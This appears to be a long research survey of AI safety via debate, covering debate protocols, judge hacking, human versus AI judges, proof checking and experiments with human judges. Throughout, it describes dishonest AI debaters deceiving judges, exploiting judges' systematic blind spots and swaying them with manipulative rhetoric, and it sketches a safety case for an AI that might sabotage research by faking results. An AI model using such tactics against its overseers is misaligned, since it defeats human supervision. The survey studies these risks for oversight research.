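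*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a protocol in which an honest debater can win with limited computing power, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge. For a piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system itself can reach the answer in a few steps.

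### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the narrowing but no longer ask Bob to find the error. Alice, the prover, argues for an answer. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer to it is yes.
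2. Alice bets that Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. If Bob's new estimates don't fit the earlier one, Alice gains by having bet in the right direction, and Bob loses the same amount.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it. In the last round, human judgment takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

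If k is the number of rounds still to come, Alice's reward in a round is

$$r_k=\rho^{-k}\,a_k\,(m_k-\hat p_k).$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is Bob's earlier estimate for the claim, and $a_k$ is Alice's bet on that estimate, which is −1 for too high, 1 for too low and 0 for about right. The protocol draws true-or-false answers at random from Bob's estimates for the subclaims, and $m_k$ is 1 if those answers make the claim true and 0 otherwise. If Bob said 90% but the subclaim estimates imply 60%, a bet on "too high" earns Alice an average of 0.3 times the stake. The stake, $\rho^{-k}$, grows by a factor of ρ each round, so catching an inconsistency in Bob's estimates late makes up for anything Alice lost earlier. Alice also gets a small reward at the start when its answer agrees with Bob's estimate.

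Suppose Alice offers an obfuscated argument with 100 subclaims, all of which have to be true, and neither debater can find the false one. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Bob can then consistently give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. The subclaim Alice picks will probably be true, so Bob's estimate will be off by only one percentage point and Alice can earn very little. Alice also misses the starting reward, because Bob put the chance of Alice's answer at zero.

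But Bob could say the same about a correct argument with 100 necessary steps. An honest Alice would again find Bob's estimates wrong by only a point each. The protocol therefore needs arguments that don't depend so heavily on single subclaims, and its stability assumption makes this precise. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le \rho\,\varepsilon .$$

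For the argument with 100 necessary steps, ρ is 100, since a 1% doubt about each step can overturn the conclusion completely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most published studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of those in favour, would have to be wrong, so ρ is only 4. Bob can't deny the conclusion without putting at least 25% doubt on some favourable study, and an honest Alice can challenge that estimate.

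If Alice has no stable argument for a correct answer, the protocol rejects the answer. Rejecting a correct answer is safer than accepting a wrong one, but the protocol could exclude a lot, including many mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest leaving those parts to proof-checking software and using debate for less clear-cut evidence. Their earlier definition of stability made the main theorem wrong, and their July 2026 revision fixes the error.

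The proof shows that an honest Bob needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, provided each split has few subclaims, because the computing power he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims. But the proof shows only that such a Bob exists, and the procedure that constructs him uses the correct answers. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

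The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. In training, honest answers earn Alice more overall, but the protocol may still reward a wrong answer to a particular question. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for every question, with a simpler protocol. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those subclaims, Bob shows this and Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random to examine next, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

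Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when in fact no majority does. She must then have miscounted at least a sixth of all the papers, so a paper picked at random from those she counts as supporters will be a miscounted one at least a quarter of the time. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single miscounted paper could reverse the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Bob can have that argument rejected as too sensitive to a single error.

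With ρ equal to 4 and three rounds of splitting, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. Running about 190 debates raises that chance to 95%, whereas following every branch of three 99-way splits would lead to nearly a million final questions. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such problems if its only access to the judge is through questions and answers.

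These calculations assume a perfect judge. If the judge makes a random mistake on 1% of final questions, an honest Alice will lose at least one of the 190 debates about 85% of the time, so a single loss no longer proves that Alice was wrong. Running more debates can fix this, because a dishonest Alice will still lose more often than an honest one.

### How few judgments a debate needs

When Bob can always locate the error, one check is enough. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to read to reach the right verdict. They call the minimum the "debate query complexity".

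Their method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, then the result and the two inputs. For a computation of s steps this takes at most

$$\log_2 s+3$$

bits. A computation of a trillion steps needs 43, and 40 of those only tell the judge where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that, for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the length of the question.

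They illustrate this with a million-bit question that takes around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. Twenty is roughly the minimum when the answer depends on every bit of the question. The upper limit they prove also depends on the size of the computation, as the trillion-step example shows, but it is still tiny. Alice does more of the work, because she has to write everything out. The proof doesn't deal with obfuscated arguments, because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

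The result could save money on experts' time. It also means that the whole verdict can depend on one small judgment, which the proof assumes the judge gets right.

### When the judge is wrong about the final question

Suppose the judge in the counting debate firmly believes that 57 is prime. It is right about the other 63 numbers, so its accuracy is 98%. Alice can still win every time by making 57 the extra prime. If Bob traces the error to 57, as the rules intend, the judge will rule for Alice. If he challenges anything else, Alice wins because her claim there is true.

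Suppose a judge faces 1,000 possible final questions, gets 990 right and always gets the other ten wrong. The judge is right 99% of the time if the final question is picked at random, but always wrong if a dishonest debater can steer every debate to one of the ten, and repeating the debate doesn't help. A debater who can do this in only 30% of debates still lowers the judge's accuracy to about 69%. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the worst case unless something prevents the debaters from influencing which questions come up. In recursive debate they always have some influence, because one debater chooses how to split each claim.

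Li and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for every question and against any strategy Alice might use. But they define the judge's answers to the final questions as correct, so the guarantee doesn't cover systematic errors by the judge. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata focus their objection on these errors. "Judge hacking" means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, though a jury of varied judges might reduce the risk.

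A defender of debate can reply that the argument about 57 stopped too early. Bob should add that 3 × 19 = 57, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues allow for this by letting debates continue even after the judge feels sure. The reply works when a simpler fact exposes the mistake and the judge will accept that fact. Irving and colleagues also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion, which may persist however many steps are added.

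Pointing out the flaw doesn't always help AI judges either. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also looked at 12 mistakes by the same judge on a logical reasoning task. Eleven came directly from the judge's own logical errors, and the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. Because the sample included only mistakes, it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### What a safety case would require of the judge

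A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for a hypothetical AI system that might sabotage the research it does inside an AI company, for example by faking results. Training by debate is supposed to limit how often the system gives wrong answers. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about the remaining errors, so their argument works only where serious harm would take many bad actions.

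The people who judge the debates must have limited systematic error. Because people can't judge every debate, an AI model would usually imitate them, and it mustn't add much systematic error of its own. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training. They don't say how much systematic error is acceptable, and list this as an unsolved problem.

One proposed safeguard is to hold several debates about each finished research paper and have the company use the paper only if the judge finds it true every time. This guards against a judge's random errors, but a paper with a falsehood that the judge always accepts will pass every check. Another proposal is to let debaters block questions that people are likely to get wrong, which would help with known biases.

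Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case along these lines. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues more broadly that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a system once it is built, while established safety engineering considers how to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. For debate, an obvious hazard to plan for is a judge with an undiscovered blind spot.

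Trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, could provide some of the missing evidence, though good results there may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. The choice of test questions also matters, because the safety case depends on judges being reliable on the questions that debates bring them, and debaters help choose those questions. Testing the judge in the earlier example on a random 100 of the 1,000 final questions would have about a 35% chance of missing all ten of its errors. A more useful test would pay skilled debaters to find the errors.

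## The case for human judges and the case for AI judges

The rules of a debate can narrow a dispute, but a judge always has to settle what is left, and developers must decide whether that judge will be a person or an AI model. The arguments on each side concern accuracy, whose values an AI system should learn, who is responsible for a bad verdict and how much a verdict costs.

### People as the source of values

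Developers want AI systems to do what people want, but people can't write that down as a set of rules. Irving and Askell (2019) base their case for human judges on this problem in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Developers can instead ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better, train a model on the answers, and then train the AI system to score well with that model. A system can learn what the world is like from books and websites, but it needs human answers to separate good patterns from bad ones. On this view, everything an AI judge has learned about human values came from people, and it may have learned some of it wrongly.

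For some questions, the right answer depends on what a particular group thinks. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. The correct choice may be to return at least half in one community and a different amount in another. Irving and Askell suggest that one could find a community's answer by asking earlier players how much the second player should return.

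Irving and Askell's target is the answer a person would give if they had all the relevant knowledge, unlimited time to think and their biases pointed out to them. Philosophers call this state reflective equilibrium. People's first answers may be wrong because people have biases, lack expertise and can think through only so much. Debate is meant to get closer to the target by asking which option the judge prefers after hearing the arguments.

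They give an example from hiring. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent about 5,000 résumés in response to job advertisements, and response rates for otherwise identical résumés differed depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. If a debater had to argue openly against a candidate because of the name, the argument might look so obviously racist that some judges would drop the bias. An experimenter could measure the improvement without knowing which candidates deserved the job, since most people agree that the hiring decision shouldn't depend on the name.

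The same procedure could make a prejudiced judge worse, because debaters would learn to supply the arguments that judge likes. Irving and Askell therefore expect debate to amplify both the strengths and the weaknesses of human judges, and they want social scientists to find out which people judge well. Their example is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting study in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, year after year. Brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one or two years later, and the best forecasters did better in teams. Irving and Askell hope a similar effort could find or train "superjudges".

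The argument from values applies best to questions about what people want, such as where to go on holiday, and has little bearing on factual questions, such as whether 57 is prime. Many questions mix the two. Whether an injury counts as malpractice depends on medicine and law, but also on how much care people think a doctor owes a patient.

Even for questions of value, developers have to choose whose judgments to use. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that human judgments matter at every stage of training and oversight. They list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgment, limited attention, limited expertise, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and "plural and contested values". A few hundred paid judges may share values that the system's users don't.

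### Mistakes that judges share with debaters

A person may also be more likely than a related AI model to notice a debater's mistakes. AI models tend to make the same errors, especially when they come from the same developer, so an AI judge may find a false claim convincing for the same reason the debater did.

Plain accuracy can hide this problem. In an invented example, a person and an AI model related to the debater each judge the same 100 answers, 80 of them correct:

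| | Person | Related AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 15 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 7% | 14% |

The AI model is better than the human judges at recognizing correct answers, perhaps because it would have solved those problems the same way. But it also accepts more than twice as many wrong answers, and in training, accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

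Human judges' errors are also correlated with the debaters' errors, because AI models learn from human writing, including its misconceptions, and many have been trained further on human verdicts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which some of AI judges' biases resembled people's and others differed.

A judge who makes different errors can still make too many. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the research into whether an AI system is safe is hard to supervise, and that human approval of this hard-to-supervise work doesn't indicate that it is correct. It adds that debate may not help, because nobody has a good way to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. If two debaters agree on a faulty measurement, a human judge will probably accept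 it too.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, treats human error as something the judging process should be designed to handle. It lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the possible causes. In one example, people judge code that an AI system has written but can't tell from reading it whether it will run. AISI asks whether it would help to give more weight to confident judges, to let judges talk before they decide, or to let them question the AI system. It also asks whether judges with AI assistants would ignore good advice or follow bad advice without question. These are open research questions, so the agenda supports human judges mainly by suggesting ways to improve their judgments.

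### Responsibility and the appearance of scrutiny

A human judge can be held accountable for a verdict. A court can question an expert witness about a report, and an employer can discipline a reviewer who approves work without reading it. Voudouris and colleagues point out that AI systems operate without the social norms and institutions that make it acceptably safe to delegate to people. Their point is about AI agents that carry out tasks, but it applies equally to AI judges.

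How much a human judge's responsibility matters depends on the job. A manager who hears two AI systems argue about a candidate and then decides whether to interview them is responsible for that decision. An online worker who judges one debate for a few dollars has hardly any responsibility for the model later trained on the verdict. That responsibility lies with the developer, as it would if the judge were an AI model.

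People may also accept a decision more readily if a human made it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 7,651 participants, who evaluated decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. According to a seminar announcement of the same title from NJB, a Dutch law journal, the researchers assigned participants to these decision-makers at random and varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief.

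Participants found the algorithm's decisions less fair than a human's. The difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. This review removed the difference completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token human oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

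The experiments measured how fair people thought court decisions were, and did not involve the training of AI systems. If people react the same way to AI judges, a company could have an employee glance at each verdict and gain most of the public trust that a careful review would earn. Anyone assessing such a process would need to know how long the reviewers spend on each case, what they can check and how often they overrule the AI judge.

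### What a verdict costs

Careful human review is expensive. Liu and colleagues paid people $4.50 to judge one debate about a detective story, which they expected to take 15 minutes, plus 50 cents if the judge picked the real culprit. They discarded 31 of the 400 responses because the person failed a check on the story or read implausibly fast. If all 400 people received the base payment, each usable verdict cost about $4.88 before bonuses.

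In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik reports that an evaluation costs about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. A human verdict at $4.50 therefore costs about 4,500 times as much as one from Gemini and 300 times as much as one from Claude. The tasks weren't the same, since people in the detective study also did a practice round and answered questionnaires, and an AI judge costs more when it has more to read. But even if a full debate cost Gemini ten times as much to judge, a human verdict would still cost 450 times as much as Gemini's.

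A training run with 125,000 exchanges and eight votes on each, the number Alice and Bob's judge gave, would need a million verdicts. People without special expertise, paid $18 an hour, would need 250,000 hours to give them, at a cost of $4.5 million. The cheap AI judge would cost about $1,000.

RLHF avoids most of this cost by using a model that predicts people's verdicts, but that model is an AI judge too, and it can make mistakes that those people would not. So in large training runs, the practical choice is often between an AI judge that imitates people's verdicts on similar questions and one that relies on its general training and a set of instructions.

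Reviewing many cases also strains a human judge's attention. AISI notes that auditors find it difficult to stay alert for the rare failure when nearly everything they see is fine. An AI judge that starts afresh on every case doesn't get tired, but it may miss the same kind of failure every time.

### Testing one judge thousands of times

A developer can freeze an AI judge, so that the model doesn't change between uses, and then test it as often as needed. Soumik tested five AI judges on 975 items from three collections, with nine methods for reducing bias. Running every judge on every item with every method would have produced about 44,000 verdicts. The same number of human verdicts, at $4.50 each, would have cost nearly $200,000.

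Freezing a judge also allows a cleaner comparison. Liu and colleagues tested whether changing the style of an argument would change the verdict. Six AI models each judged all 68 versions of the debates, with no memory of the earlier ones, so the researchers could compare each model's verdict on an altered debate with its verdict on the original. A person who has read one version of a detective story can't forget it before reading another, so each person judged only one debate and the researchers compared groups. They planned for five people per altered debate and 20 per original. In a group of five, one person's verdict can move the result by 20 percentage points.

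Repeated testing matters most for systematic errors. The judge in the earlier example always gets the same ten of 1,000 possible final questions wrong. A developer who knows the answers can find all ten errors by running the cheap AI judge on every question, which costs about a dollar. The same test would take a person 250 hours, and the results might not apply to anyone else.

Such testing works only for questions with known answers, and the results may not apply to a newer version of the judge. A frozen judge is also easier to exploit, because a debater in training can try thousands of arguments on it and keep the ones that work, just as the developer can run thousands of tests to find its errors. A changing group of human judges is harder for the debater to predict, though training will still reward a trick that works on most people.

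### Hundreds of manuscripts and too few readers

Some arguments are too technical for almost any human judge. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If an expert needed a week to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 14 years of work.

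OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. One of the three was about "Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds", a topic on which few people could judge an argument. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 14 more manuscripts that needed repairs within four days of the release, and say that this is normal at the frontier of mathematics.

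Debate could help here by pointing a reader to the faulty sign, but the reader would still need to understand the question. Irving and Askell held an informal debate about whether two classes of computational problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. The layperson who judged it misunderstood the question and so believed the lying expert. The honest expert didn't know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the misunderstanding. In their next attempt, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout.

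An AI judge with broad technical training has an advantage over laypeople, and over most mathematicians outside their own field, because it is less likely to misunderstand the terms of a question and can read a long proof in minutes. But it might still have missed the sign error, which came from a model strong enough to solve hundreds of open problems.

### Why a proof checker is different from a judge

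According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the proof language Lean, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code, while about 45% of the 722 did. When someone writes a proof in Lean, a program can check every step against fixed logical rules, and it rejects the proof if any step fails. Good writing doesn't affect that check, but it may sway a judge who has to decide how far to believe claims they can't verify.

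The checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the code, but it can't confirm that this statement means what the paper says. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural-looking version in Lean is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would find that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the paper's claim is easier to miss. For around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

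A person therefore still has to compare two statements, which is usually much less work than checking a proof. Leech and colleagues describe a 199-page paper on the Riemann zeta function whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Like recursive debate, the checker reduces a long argument to something short enough to read, but its result doesn't depend on an opponent finding the error.

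Sometimes the statement being proved is long. The company Axiom produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, and Xena had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked them all. The checker can also have faults, and Lean has had the kind of bug that could let a false proof through. Developers can fix such a bug for every later proof, but a bias in a person or an AI model is harder to fix.

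Proof checkers can settle only claims that someone can state formally. No one can formally state what makes a summary fair or a candidate worth interviewing, so these questions still need a judge. Readers may also learn nothing from a checked proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) gives as a reason to keep human understanding central that mathematicians could use the new ideas in OpenAI's papers for all sorts of new things if they understood them. A human judge who follows a whole argument gains some of that understanding.

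### What would decide between them

The case for human judges depends largely on whether people get closer to the truth by hearing arguments from AI systems that know more than they do, and on whether selecting and training judges helps, as it did with forecasters. Experiments also need to show whether people can resist arguments designed to exploit their biases. If they can't, a model trained on their verdicts will learn to make those arguments.

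An AI judge's low price is useful only if the judge rejects enough of the debaters' wrong answers, including those it would have given itself. Its usefulness also depends on how easily the length, order and style of the arguments sway it, and on whether its error rates stay the same after a debater has trained against it.

The accuracy of human judges and of AI judges does not show how often the two are wrong about the same questions. If they tend to be wrong about different ones, a few human verdicts could expose many of an AI judge's errors. But adding a person would make the process more expensive and more trusted without making it more accurate if the same arguments fool both.

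## Do human judges reach the truth when AI systems argue?

In two recent experiments, people got closer to the truth after reading two AI systems argue opposite sides, but not after consulting a single system that argued for one answer. In a third experiment, a debater could also win votes through the way it presented its case. Earlier trials, most of which used human debaters, gave conflicting results.

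### Trials with people as debaters

The early trials used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid experienced writers to argue in at most 500 characters for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one, and to select a few short passages as evidence. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. On some questions they saw only the story, on others they also saw the selected passages, and on the rest they saw the arguments as well. They did worst with the story alone and best with the passages but no arguments.

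One possible reason was that neither writer had answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired more writers to attack each argument, and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges were right 72% of the time with the arguments and counterarguments and 75% without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the scoring gave judges a strong reason to abstain if unsure, they chose the wrong answer about 13% of the time with or without the arguments.

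In both trials the judges could search the story, so reading the arguments left them less time for the text. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges could not read the story. They saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, answered each other round by round, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants told to defend the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time.

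When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy: judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 offered fewer useful quotations and often repeated them. It also defended wrong answers unconvincingly, so judges had less need of an opponent to expose false claims. They were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

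These accuracy figures hide how badly some judges misjudged their own certainty. Each judge ended with a probability p for the answer that turned out to be correct, and received a score of

$$\log_2 p-0.05\,t,$$

where t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1, while one who is 99% sure of the wrong answer scores less than −6. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but judges of GPT-4 debates averaged −1.20. They picked the right answer 78% of the time, yet would have scored better by saying 50% at the start, because their confident mistakes cost them so much.

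Judges reached the wrong verdict in roughly two dozen of the 154 human debates. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after a single round, before either side could reply. Some debates had more than one problem. More skilled debaters and more patient judges might avoid many of these mistakes. But in 29% of the wrong verdicts, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition the judge held, and a more skilled dishonest debater could do that more often.

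### Debates about unfamiliar technologies

Because the stories were fiction, the judges started with no opinion about the answers. Carro and colleagues wanted judges who already had opinions. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including mirror-image biological molecules, exascale computers and supersonic airliners. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The judges were told not to look anything up.

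One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater with the true statement argued that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976 and that an American ban had shut it out of profitable routes across the country. Its opponent replied that the United States had only funded research, which had failed, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who has never heard of Concorde can't check either account, and even the aircraft and dates that the first debater cites could be invented.

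Before the debate, 38 of 92 judges (41.3%) chose the true statement, and afterwards 53 did (57.6%). Nineteen had switched to the right answer and four had switched away from it. In the consultancy version, 80 other people questioned a consultant who had been assigned a side. More of them changed their minds, but 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

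The 16-point gain after debate is probably too high an estimate. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, and when a group starts below 50%, some of its members can improve the score just by guessing again. Two more groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Accuracy rose from 52% to 63% among the 127 people in one group and from 50% to 54% among the 105 in the other, though neither rise was statistically significant on its own. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. Of the 324 people, 58 corrected a mistake and 25 made a new one. A gain of about ten points is therefore a better estimate. Weaker AI models that judged these debates showed no consistent gain.

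Judges' general beliefs about the technology made a large difference to their accuracy. Among the 47 judges in the original debate group who began with a true general belief, such as that supersonic airliners have existed, accuracy rose from 62% to 70%. Among the 45 who began with a false one, it rose from 20% to 44%. This second group improved more, partly because they had more mistakes to correct, but they were still wrong more often than right.

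Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learn something from a debate beyond who won it. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. The group answered correctly 58% of the time, about as often as people who answered the question under debate. With so few people, though, guessing could also have produced this result.

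### How confident judges were

Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, but it also raised accuracy. A developer who took confidence as a sign of a good verdict would therefore wrongly prefer consultancy.

Among people who had all read a debate, confidence was more informative. Carro and colleagues combined the debate group with the larger of the two discussion groups, using the answers people gave before any discussion. Overall, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% sure and 75% of those who were at least 85% sure. A developer could therefore get more accurate verdicts by ignoring less confident judges, but the 85% cut-off would leave only 28% of the verdicts. Judges who met that cut-off were still overconfident, since only three quarters of them were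 right.

People who had been less sure before the debate gained about four percentage points more from it. There were too few people to establish that a difference this small was real, but it would make sense if debate works best on people who haven't made up their minds.

### Judges with strong views about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied judges who had already made up their minds about COVID-19. From 650 people screened, the study selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 with skeptical ones. Each judged several claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. In debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. In consultancies, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random. The AI systems had reference material to cite, and the judges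 could question them over three rounds. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

The table compares these results with those of the other experiments that included both procedures. Nearly all the judges of the QuALITY stories started close to 50%.

| Experiment | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultancy: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | about 50% → 84% | about 50% → 74% |
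| The same experiment, GPT-4 debaters | about 50% → 78% | about 50% → 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, original debate group | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The larger gains in the QuALITY experiment probably reflect its information gap.

Consultancy did badly with COVID-19 claims because people often believed a consultant who was wrong. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. Judges abandoned that answer in about half of these sessions, and those with mainstream views did so in 60% of such sessions. Consultants who were right corrected three quarters of the judges who had started out wrong. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong less often in debate, in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

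Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points, from 64% to 71% for people with mainstream views and from 62% to 69% for skeptics. The groups started at similar accuracy, so many of the claims were apparently details that people's general views didn't settle. For example, someone can be certain that masks work without knowing how much worse a homemade cloth mask is than a surgical one. In the experiment on unfamiliar technologies, by contrast, a false general belief usually led people to the false statement. The seven-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how much debate can help someone whose convictions directly contradict the truth.

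Rahman and colleagues also measured calibration, or how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy, with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone with no information could score 0.25 by answering 50% every time, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

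### AI judges with human profiles

Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the profiles of their human judges, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge debates in their place. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also knew the profile and 77.3% when they didn't, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a profile. The researchers conclude that AI judges with human profiles may be useful for supervising advanced AI systems.

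These judges don't seem to have worked by imitating the people they were modelled on. On the same debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge 66% of the time with the profile and 68% without it. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree in about 61% of cases even if their mistakes were unrelated. The profiles may have improved accuracy for some other reason, such as prompting the model to weigh the arguments differently.

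Such different mistakes would make the AI judges useful as a second opinion, unless they miss the same things as the debaters, which were also GPT-4o. The model's training data may also have included the COVID-19 research, in which case some of the judges' accuracy came from that data and not from the debate.

### Rhetoric in debates about detective stories

In all these experiments, the two debaters argued in much the same way. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when only one debater uses manipulative rhetoric. The debates were about four short detective stories that the judges hadn't read. One AI system accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had found most suspicious, so the wrong answer was always tempting. Both debaters had to stick to the facts of the story, but they could choose which facts to stress.

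In one story, a school's star quarterback disappears before a big game. His mother has locked him in at home because she thinks football is too dangerous. One debater accuses the mother, and the other accuses the quarterback of staging his own disappearance. The mother says she knew something was wrong when she found his packed lunch still on the kitchen counter, but his friends have seen the lunch in his school locker.

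Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in four ways:

- Anchoring changed where information appeared, so that an early point would frame what followed.
- Fallacies added bad reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon replaced plain wording with technical or legal-sounding language.
- Verbosity made the argument longer and added another supporting reason.

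They changed only one side's speeches in each debate, applying each technique sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the other side.

Rewriting one side's arguments with manipulative rhetoric moved the 369 judges' verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would have chosen that side. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. Only a fraction of the judges saw each technique, so no single estimate was statistically significant, and the differences between them could easily be chance. The verbosity result is also hard to attribute to length, because the verbose debaters had an extra reason to offer.

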